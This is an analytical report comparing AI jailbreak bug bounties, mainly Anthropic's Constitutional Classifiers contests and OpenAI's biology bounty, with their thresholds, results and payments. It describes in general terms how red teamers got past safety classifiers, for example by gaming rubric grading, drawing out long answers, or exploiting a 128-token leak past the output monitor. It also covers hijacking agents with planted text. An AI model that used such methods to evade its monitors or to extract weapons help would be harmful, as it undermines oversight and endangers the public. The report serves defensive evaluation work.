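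SecureBio's results for Astra are less favorable. It tested the model with safeguards on, using BioTIER, a set of harmful and harmless biology requests. The safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. About one in six of the requests SecureBio wanted refused therefore got a substantive answer. Some of those answers may have been harmless, since SecureBio noted when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol that such answers vary widely in risk. SecureBio and OpenAI may also disagree about which requests should be refused. But anyone can get an answer to a request that SecureBio would refuse and OpenAI would allow without using a jailbreak, and the bounty offers no prize for finding such a request.

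## How Anthropic's jailbreak bounties work and what they found

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was paying for universal jailbreaks almost a year before OpenAI, and it has published far more about the results. It already had an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models, and in August 2024 it announced another for safeguards it had not yet released. The new bounty offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area such as chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic partnered with HackerOne, which hosts bug bounties for other companies. Researchers had until 16 August to apply, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024).

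The new safeguards were two monitors that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks Claude's answer as it appears and can stop it midway. Anthropic trains both on examples that AI models generate from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

### The first contest

Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to the contest, based on their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement, according to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They included university professors, contractors who test models for a living, and newcomers. The team counts 183 of them, fewer than half, as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 messages and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

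Anthropic gave contestants ten CBRN questions, chosen so that the answers would not be dangerous in themselves, and a description of how the safeguards fitted together. For most of the contest, contestants could submit a set of answers, learn which ones had passed, and try once more. Anthropic paid more for reports that answered more questions, up to $15,000.

The team estimated the contestants' effort by dividing its usage logs into short blocks of time, counting the blocks in which each person was active, and adjusting the totals using contestants' self-reported hours from a survey. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in Anthropic's publicity is at the low end of that range, though the team warns that people may have overstated their hours. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in all, or about $20 per estimated hour.

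### Why the jailbreak has to be universal

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that reliably gets past the safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and produces highly detailed, specific harmful information. They have in mind a person without expert training, and they give three reasons why such a person would need a jailbreak like this:

- Reliability matters because a novice can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.
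- Coverage matters because a complex scientific process has many steps, and the novice may need help with most of them.
- Detail matters because general knowledge doesn't get anyone through a technical procedure.

OpenAI's argument for focusing on universal jailbreaks is mostly that a single one works on many questions. Anthropic's definition also takes answer quality into account, so it excludes a jailbreak that works on every question but makes the answers vague.

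The team illustrates the value of partial protection with a simple model of a many-step process. The best contestant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so the model assumes that an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at every step is then 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, for ten steps and about 0.004% for twenty. The model also assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, but the contest questions were not equally hard. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest.

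Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would still reveal worrying gaps. But Anthropic did pay for partial jailbreaks and published how well they worked.

### How a rubric decides whether an answer counts

To measure how detailed a contestant's answers were, Anthropic first had a model without safeguards answer each question. An AI model then drew up a rubric of the key facts that tended to appear in those answers. A grading model counted how many of these facts the contestant's answer contained and compared the total with the unguarded model's average.

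Suppose the forbidden question is how to bake sourdough bread, and the unguarded model's answers, which cover details such as the ratio of flour to water, the rising time and the oven temperature, score 10 points on average. If a contestant gets an answer worth 6 points, it passes the half-detail threshold of 5 points but fails the strict threshold, which requires about as much detail as the unguarded model gives.

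The score measures how much information came out, not whether it was the part somebody needed. If the 6 points in the same example cover everything up to shaping the dough but nothing about the oven, a beginner can't bake the loaf. An experienced baker may have needed only one of the 6.

Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports in the contest mostly exploited the grading. Some contestants asked a milder question than the one on the list, and others obtained very long answers that earned points through sheer length. The team believes many of these answers were much less useful than one would expect from their scores.

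The half-detail threshold also gave contestants no reason to improve an answer once it passed, because an answer that barely passed earned as much money as one that matched the unguarded model's. Their results under the strict threshold may therefore understate what they could have achieved.

### What the first contest found

At half detail, none of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. Under the strict threshold, no report answered more than five, and the best contestant answered six across several reports.

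Whether this means nobody found a universal jailbreak depends partly on the definition. Nine answers out of ten would seem to be "the vast majority", but the contest required all ten. The strict results support Anthropic's conclusion more firmly, since no report came close to a vast majority at that level, though the doubt about contestants' incentives still applies.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but the team traced it to a fault in the way Anthropic had installed the safeguards. The answer monitor was supposed to stop the text as soon as it detected harmful content, but up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) could still reach the contestant, enough for a fairly long paragraph. Because the monitor had detected the content, the team did not count the report as a defeat for the classifiers, though the distinction would not matter to an attacker. Anthropic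 later changed its position somewhat, and by May 2025 it recognized jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

The more serious limitation is that the safeguards were too strict to use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. Safeguards that block so much will also block many attacks. The team then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It stopped over 95% of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for Claude alone, but the contestants had not attacked that version.

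### A week open to everyone

Anthropic ran a public demo of an improved system from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anyone could try to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as levels. Two days into the demo, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's post about the research, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. The 339 participants are those who passed the first level, so presumably more people tried. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two.

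Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because the contestant had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and substantially rework the prompt for some others. The remaining two did not qualify. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* explains that they had used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 to all four, including two it had promised nothing.

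The successful entrants each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). All entrants together spent 3,700 hours, or 925 for each of the four successes, and found only one clear universal jailbreak. The 50-hour figure is a better guide to what a very skilled attacker might need, and the larger figures to what an attacker of average ability might need.

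Even a good jailbreak did not automatically work on the next question. Contestants who had passed seven levels needed at least three more hours to pass the eighth, and they had needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader to pass the sixth. They had an easier task than real attackers, who have no grader and would have to try an answer to find out whether it was right. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a released product it could investigate users who kept triggering them. But the classifiers that Anthropic planned to release were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they might have been weaker than those in the demo.

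The pass marks were uneven too. The sixth question required 4 points, or 42% of the unguarded model's average score of 9.6. The second also required 4 points, but that was 91% of the unguarded model's average of 4.4. Successful jailbreaks outscored the unguarded model on the second question, but across all eight questions they contained only about 69% as much rubric detail as its answers. Anthropic thinks this is largely because people moved on as soon as they passed.

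The grader, a version of Claude, refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that correcting the grader's errors would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions, and it regraded the work of two people who had been stopped at the last level.

### From experiment to standing safeguard

In May 2025, Anthropic raised the top prize to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of updated, unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). The programme was invitation-only, though newcomers could apply. It ended on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty covering the classifiers on Claude Opus 4.

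Anthropic had built these classifiers for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it requires for models that might significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. ASL-3 has much the same function as the safeguards OpenAI requires at High, and the two companies make similar arguments. Anthropic expects an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it lists a permanent bounty, paying $1,500 to $26,000, among the measures that make those answers difficult to get.

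Unlike OpenAI's system cards, the ASL-3 report predicts how often universal jailbreaks will be available. Anthropic expects highly effective, publicly known ones to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, which would still allow up to 73 days a year. But an attacker who needed help for months would have to keep finding new jailbreaks as Anthropic fixed the old ones.

Anthropic also considers the possibility that a jailbreak could sell for more than the bounty. It says it will monitor black markets and the number of active red teamers, and may raise its payments if they are too low. It calculates that someone who wins the top reward for a jailbreak that took 50 hours earns $520 an hour. The demo paid about $15 an hour when averaged over all participants' time, including that of contestants who found nothing.

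The bounties also supply Anthropic with training data. It took about 16,000 prompts from the red teaming in the first contest, had AI models write variations on those from the first half of the period, and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to create and another hour or two to test, though putting it into use could take days. But false alarms rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of advanced biology questions.

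Anthropic tested whether a working jailbreak would help a novice by asking 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to obtain a virus. Eight used a jailbroken model, eight used an unguarded model, and eight had only internet search. The group with the jailbroken model did no better than the group with only internet search, while the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit because the groups were so small, and Anthropic cautions that other jailbreaks may do less damage to a model's abilities. Still, the result supports Anthropic's decision to grade answers for detail.

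### Four systems under the same attack

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) has the most useful results. It compares four classifier systems that bounty participants attacked using eight CBRN questions. The oldest checks prompts and answers separately. The second, an "exchange classifier", checks each answer together with the prompt that produced it. The third uses a classifier that takes little compute to pick out suspicious exchanges for a stronger one to check. The fourth, the production system, guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses the model's internal activity for the first check.

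The team counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answers at least six of the eight questions at half detail.

| System | Messages from red teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million messages | Attacks answering all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | None at similar detail |
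| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | None at half detail |

The older system had the same basic design as the one in the first contest, which nobody won, but it refused far fewer ordinary requests. Contestants found four universal jailbreaks for it, which took 27 hours each on average, and one for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. The first contest's result was therefore little evidence of how the design would perform at a refusal rate customers could accept.

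The bounty for the two-stage system is an even clearer example of how a contest without a winner can make a system look stronger than it is. No participant got all eight answers at a level of detail similar to an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

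Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. That is the lowest rate of the four, but a single discovery is very little to base a ranking on. If discoveries occur at random, and λ is the number to be expected, the chance of seeing no more than one is:

P(0 or 1) = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 messages would produce 1.7 discoveries on average, with a 48% chance of no more than one. At the older system's rate, that chance would still be 12%. The production system may well be the strongest, but these figures don't establish that. By the rule of three, the hours without a universal jailbreak are compatible with an average search time as short as about 580 hours.

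Comparisons between the systems are also imperfect because Anthropic changed the contest. For the last two systems, it replaced four of the questions, gave red teamers the old ones with their rubrics to practise on, and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000. It paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. It also added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail, which gave red teamers a reason to continue after reaching 50%.

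### Anthropic's terms in 2026

The top rewards in the January 2026 paper range from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. Anthropic describes its HackerOne bounties as private. Since May 2025, it has also accepted reports from people who notice universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media or public forums.

Anthropic's bounty for ordinary security flaws excludes jailbreaks. In its policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic directs anyone who finds one to a separate email address. For security flaws, it lets researchers publish once it has confirmed in writing that they can, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organizations. It also promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. Since jailbreaks are out of scope, a person who emails one can't assume that these terms apply.

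An AI security researcher says that a jailbreak of Claude still works and that Anthropic does not answer emails about it, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026). The researcher and collaborators at a software security institute described several ways around Claude's protections in July. This is one person's account, but a company that relies on outsiders to report jailbreaks needs to reply to them.

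Anthropic's newest bounty is a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get models to help with hacking. It followed an incident in June 2026, when Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5, a newly released Anthropic model, to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government responded with export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, and Anthropic suspended access to both for everyone until the controls were lifted. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Anthropic post that announced the bounty, classes the jailbreak as minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also says that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is "probably impossible".

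So a jailbreak that would not have qualified for a universal jailbreak bounty took a major model off the market for more than two weeks. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber misuse that rates jailbreaks by their breadth, how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how easily an attacker can turn them into an attack, and how easily an attacker can find them. Anthropic can also raise the rating of a narrow jailbreak if it produces one sufficiently dangerous result. The same approach would suit biology, at least for a trained attacker who is stuck at a single step.

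Anthropic's statements about its newest models are less informative than the counts in the January paper. Anthropic reported that government, private and internal teams spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic says in a discussion of cyber safeguards that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

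Disputes over individual jailbreaks are also harder to settle without published grading. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information, as Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek.

### Anthropic's design and OpenAI's compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
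| Timing | Unreleased safeguards at first, later also released models | Released models |
| Threshold | Half of an unguarded model's detail, with payment by number of questions answered | Every question answered with one prompt; standard for a successful answer not published |
| Openness | Invited researchers, plus one week open to all | Accepted applicants only |
| Secrecy | Winners named and attacks described in general terms | NDA on prompts, answers, findings and communications |
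| Published results | Hours, scores, payments and numbers of jailbreaks | None |

Testing before release is safer because Anthropic can fix a weakness before attackers can use it, but the company may then release something different from what was tested, as it did after the first contest. OpenAI's contestants attack the product that the public uses, with its safeguards working together, so OpenAI learns something about its actual exposure whether they succeed or fail. Anthropic gained some of this advantage when it extended its bounty to Opus 4.

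Neither approach finds a safeguard that is switched off in a place contestants don't test. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report.

Anthropic's thresholds are better for measuring progress. Its rubric sets a standard that contestants can understand, and paying for partial success brings in reports that an all-or-nothing contest might miss. OpenAI's requirement of a single prompt in a clean chat is a stricter test of whether a jailbreak is easy to reuse. Anthropic's contestants could spend hours adapting an attack to the next question, with feedback from a grader when they succeeded. That help probably uncovers more weaknesses, but it makes their times a poor estimate of how long a criminal would need.

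Anthropic's open week had a winner and attracted people whom a selection panel might have rejected. Anthropic could let everyone in partly because the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is much less capable than the models OpenAI treats as High. The case for vetting is stronger with those models, and Anthropic also vets participants in its continuing bounties.

The case for OpenAI's broader secrecy is weaker, since Anthropic has published its numbers, including embarrassing ones, without releasing a winning prompt. But some of Anthropic's papers describe types of attack in more detail than OpenAI would probably allow, which may help attackers as well as other developers.

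OpenAI now offers a top prize of $50,000, compared with $35,000 in Anthropic's January paper. Anthropic's terms may still appeal more to researchers who doubt that complete success is possible, because Anthropic pays something for six answers out of eight, while OpenAI pays for incomplete results at its discretion.

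## What other developers and OpenAI's other bounties pay for

Paying for jailbreaks is unusual outside OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Microsoft exclude them from their bounties for AI products. Amazon pays invited researchers for some jailbreaks, and its programme covers help with biological weapons. It is unclear whether Meta and xAI pay for jailbreaks. OpenAI excludes them from two of its three bounties.

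| Programme | Target | Entry | Top reward | Disclosure rule | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks in biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | NDA | None |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, ban evasion; no jailbreaks | Public | $7,500 | Not established | Not established |
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Software flaws | Public | $172,000 with bonuses | Allows publication | Not established |
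| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Security and abuse flaws in AI products; no jailbreaks | Public | $30,000 with bonuses | Reasonable advance notice to Google | Over $430,000 paid for AI flaws by October 2025 |
| Microsoft Copilot Bounty | Security flaws in Copilot; no harmful-content reports | Public | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion | Coordinated disclosure | Not established |
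| Amazon's private AI bounty | Nova models and some applications, including jailbreaks and CBRN misuse | Invited researchers | $25,000 | Not established | None established for the private programme |
| Meta | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| xAI | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Google's disclosure rule comes from its general bounty terms of February 2025, which predate the AI programme. The entry for OpenAI's security bounty is based on Longpre and colleagues' comparison of reporting systems.

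### Google's case for a feedback button

Google first set out rules for AI flaws in 2023, within its existing bounty for abuse of its products. Google (2023) excluded jailbreaks that affected only the user's own session. It also excluded harmful answers that people could already find online.

In October 2025, Google launched a separate bug bounty program for AI. It covers flaws in which interaction with a generative AI system is integral to the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The highest base reward is $20,000, and bonuses for report quality can raise it to $30,000.

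Most of that money is for attacks on other users. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the $20,000 goes to someone who can change a victim's account or data through a flagship product, such as Search or the Gemini app. Leaking a victim's sensitive data earns up to $15,000. Google excludes jailbreaks as a class, presumably including biological ones. It also excludes prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that someone else's AI will read. An injection that altered a victim's account would presumably still qualify because of the damage.

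Google says that a bounty isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues" and asks people to report jailbreaks through the feedback tools in its products. Google vice-presidents Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* that those tools collect the metadata its safety teams need. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security flaw, which needs a fix, from a risk of abuse inherent in a useful feature.

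This is a sensible way to handle everyday complaints. A single rude or foolish answer is not worth a bounty, but many reports together can show where a model's training went wrong. It is a poor way to learn about universal jailbreaks, however, because they take much more work to find. The people who beat Anthropic's public demo needed 50 hours on average, and few of them would have spent that long just to submit feedback.

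Google's point about metadata doesn't rule out payment either, since Google could collect feedback through the product and also pay for reports. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* asks researchers to include the ID of the conversation in which they found a flaw, which helps staff assess the report quickly. For an event in early 2026, Microsoft also asked researchers to flag the answer with the product's thumbs-down button as well as filing a bounty report.

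The exclusion of answers already available online is harder to apply to biology than it looks. Much of what an attacker needs may be in the scientific literature. OpenAI worries that a model could find the relevant pieces, put them in order and explain what went wrong when a step failed. An answer could therefore help an attacker even if every fact in it is public.

Google's stronger practical argument is that an open bounty can attract too many reports. In October 2026, it temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its separate bounty for open-source software after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). Google had complained in March about AI-generated reports that described imaginary bugs. A public bounty for biological jailbreaks would probably attract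 similar submissions, and a biologist might need to read each plausible one. Whatever its drawbacks, OpenAI's vetting keeps the number of reports manageable.

Google uses smaller groups for some AI testing. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025 that produced more than 70 reports on AI products and over $400,000 in rewards, or about $5,700 per report. Google could give a similar group a biological challenge without opening its main programme to jailbreaks, and it may do something similar through private contracts.

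### Microsoft and the missing victim

Microsoft pays $250 to $30,000 for flaws in Copilot, its AI assistant. It says the program aims to find technical vulnerabilities that directly and demonstrably affect its customers' security. The program excludes harmful content and any prompt injection that has no security impact on users other than the attacker.

That test works for stolen email but not for biological misuse, where the attacker is the user and the potential victims may never have used Copilot. Nobody has broken into anything, so a security team looking for an affected customer won't find one.

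Microsoft accepts reports of harmful content through its ordinary portal, under "AI derived harm". It doesn't pay bounties for them, but it may publicly credit a researcher whose report leads to a fix. Microsoft gives no separate reason for not paying, but the exclusion follows from its stated goal.

Microsoft also tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. But OpenAI's two public bounties don't cover jailbreaks, and its bio bounty is open only to people OpenAI has admitted. Someone who happens to find a biological jailbreak while using Copilot could report it to both companies, and neither company's published terms would entitle them to payment.

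The 2026 event, which ran from 17 February to 18 March, had slightly different rules. It covered the version of Copilot built into Microsoft's office software and was open only to participants in a live hacking contest. It excluded content that appeared inaccurate, factually incorrect or offensive, which would not rule out an accurate and dangerous answer about biology. But the price list contained only security flaws, so the narrower wording probably made no difference.

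### Amazon's invited researchers

Amazon's bounty comes closest to OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In November 2025, Amazon announced a private bounty for its Nova models and some of its AI applications, with rewards from $200 to $25,000. Amazon asks researchers to look for jailbreaks "with security impact" and for ways a model might unintentionally help with harmful activities, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear events.

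The programme began with a live event in Austin for professional security researchers and university teams that had taken part in Amazon's AI competition. Amazon planned to invite more people in early 2026. CyberScoop pointed out that this lets the company influence who tests its technology. The same objection applies to OpenAI.

Amazon's announcement doesn't define "security impact". The phrase could exclude the same jailbreaks that Microsoft's rules do, although the explicit mention of biological events suggests otherwise. Amazon also doesn't specify whether a jailbreak has to work on many questions. Its range of rewards would allow a small payment for a narrow jailbreak and a large one for a universal jailbreak, while OpenAI pays for narrow jailbreaks only at its discretion.

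Amazon has published results only for its older public bounty, which had paid more than $55,000 for over 30 confirmed findings in its AI applications, or about $1,800 each. These figures come from a different programme, so outsiders can't use them to judge how well Nova resists biological jailbreaks.

### OpenAI's three bounties

OpenAI's first bounty, opened in 2023, excluded problems with a model's behaviour. OpenAI said these were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, and that investigating them took a great deal of specialist research. It asked people to report them through a separate form.

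The bio bounty's fixed list of questions addresses half of that objection. It makes a jailbreak a discrete finding that staff can confirm, but it doesn't make the jailbreak any easier to fix.

OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty still covers conventional flaws, such as a way into another person's account. OpenAI raised the program's top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. In November 2026, OpenAI added bonuses that can bring the total to $172,000.

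Very few researchers will earn the full $172,000. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an ordinary critical flaw in a core product earns a base reward of up to $30,000, and only an exceptional one up to $100,000. The rest comes from multipliers for a good report and from a five-tier loyalty scheme. A universal biological jailbreak, at $50,000, therefore pays more than most critical flaws. But a researcher can be paid for each of several lesser security flaws, and the loyalty scheme rewards them for coming back. OpenAI has announced no similar scheme for the bio bounty.

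OpenAI also applied its new security bounty rates to reports it had not yet paid for, and it paid the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days. This removes a reason for researchers to hold back a discovery until bounties rise. The same policy would be useful in the bio bounty, where OpenAI has already doubled the prize once.

The Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI opened in March 2026, covers AI-specific dangers that don't depend on a jailbreak. Researchers can report text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak private information, or model output that exposes confidential information about the model's reasoning. The top reward is $7,500, according to Quinn at the news site Digit.

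OpenAI requires attacks that hijack agents to work at least half the time. A jailbreak that succeeded only half the time on each bio question, independently and with one try at each, would clear all five questions in about 3% of runs and all ten in about 0.1%. The difference between the bounties makes some sense, because one successful hijacking can do all the damage, while the attacker OpenAI imagines in biology needs many answers. But OpenAI could also publish a reliability standard for the bio bounty, so that contestants would know whether they may retry.

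The Safety Bug Bounty also pays for ways of evading account restrictions and bans, though no more than 15% of what OpenAI pays for a universal jailbreak. Bans matter for biology because OpenAI's case for releasing its models depends partly on them stopping an attacker who already has a jailbreak. But neither bounty requires anyone to evade bans while using a jailbreak, as a real attacker would have to do for weeks.

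Neither OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty nor its bio bounty guarantees a reward for a jailbreak that works on only one dangerous question. The Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to harm if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", a condition that repeats the objection from 2023. In the bio bounty, a single answer could earn only a discretionary award.

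### Why jailbreaks have different prices and repairs

Suppose a website shows each customer's saved address on a numbered page, and anyone can see another customer's address by changing the number in the URL. Google offered $13,337 for roughly this kind of flaw under its general rules as of February 2025. A programmer can fix it by making the server check that the page belongs to the person requesting it, which protects every page, including those no attacker has tried.

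A jailbreak has no equivalent check. OpenAI's rule depends on meaning, such as whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, and the model and the monitor have to judge that from text the attacker chooses. If OpenAI trains the monitor to recognize one way of disguising a request, a close variant may still get through. Making the monitor suspicious of everything similar also blocks answers to legitimate biologists.

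Software flaws also have variants, so the difference is one of degree. Google pays 50% more for an exceptional report that includes a proposed fix and an analysis of the root cause, partly because the analysis helps its engineers find similar flaws. Outsiders can often write such a report about software. But the model's training and the monitor's reasoning are hidden, so a jailbreaker usually doesn't know why a prompt works, and OpenAI has to work out the cause itself.

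Software flaws are also easier to price. Google bases the reward on what the flaw lets an attacker do and how sensitive the product is, then adjusts it for the quality of the report. A flaw that let an attacker run their own commands on a server earned $101,010 in Google's most sensitive services and as little as $1,337 in minor ones. Microsoft similarly pays $30,000, $20,000 or $10,000 for the same critical flaw, depending on how well the researcher documents it.

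The severity of a biological jailbreak depends on what somebody could do with the answers, and specialists may disagree about that. OpenAI pays a flat prize for completing a fixed challenge, so it doesn't have to price each report.

A simple calculation shows why a company might pay less for a jailbreak even when it takes the danger seriously:

Value of a repair = harm prevented per day × days until someone finds another way in

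If a hypothetical software repair lasts 1,000 days, a jailbreak repair lasts 20, and both prevent the same amount of harm per day, the jailbreak repair is worth a fiftieth as much. But a severe biological attack could be so much worse than a stolen account that even a short-lived jailbreak repair would be worth a great deal.

The developer also gets more than the repair. Anthropic trained a better classifier on prompts from its contest, and it learned from the hours contestants needed how hard the next jailbreak might be to find. A security team has less use for many examples of a flaw it has already fixed.

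0DIN, which buys reports about flaws in other companies' models, including Amazon's and Anthropic's, pays $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak of a model's guardrails and $15,000 for a way to extract its learned parameters. OpenAI's prize for a jailbreak that works on every question is 50 to 100 times 0DIN's price for a jailbreak. The difference suggests that ordinary jailbreaks are cheap because there are so many of them.

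### Common terms and OpenAI's own

The companies with known terms keep considerable control over payment. Google has sole discretion over whether to pay, Microsoft may reject any report it judges to fall short of its criteria, and OpenAI decides how much to pay for a partial win. Google and Microsoft want to hear about a flaw before the public does. They also base payment on what an attack achieves and pay nothing for a clever prompt with no demonstrated effect.

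Developers differ more in how they permit testing. Microsoft includes a legal safe harbour in its bounty and asks researchers to put a code in their account names, where possible, so that it can recognize them. Google can't guarantee that researchers will get back an account disabled during bounty testing, so it advises them to use a separate test account.

Companies that do pay researchers to find ways to make a model help with biological weapons vet those researchers. Amazon invites them, OpenAI selects them from applicants, and Anthropic has done both, except during one week when anyone could take part. Anthropic was also offering $25,000 for universal jailbreaks in May 2025, two months before OpenAI's first contest.

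Among the programmes whose terms are known, only OpenAI's has required contestants to get every question answered with one prompt from a clean chat. Since April 2026 it has also been the only one limited to biology, as Amazon's and Anthropic's include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its $50,000 prize is twice Amazon's maximum. Only OpenAI has publicly announced a non-disclosure agreement that covers everything a contestant does, including prompts and emails. Amazon may impose equally strict terms on the researchers it invites, but it has not published them.
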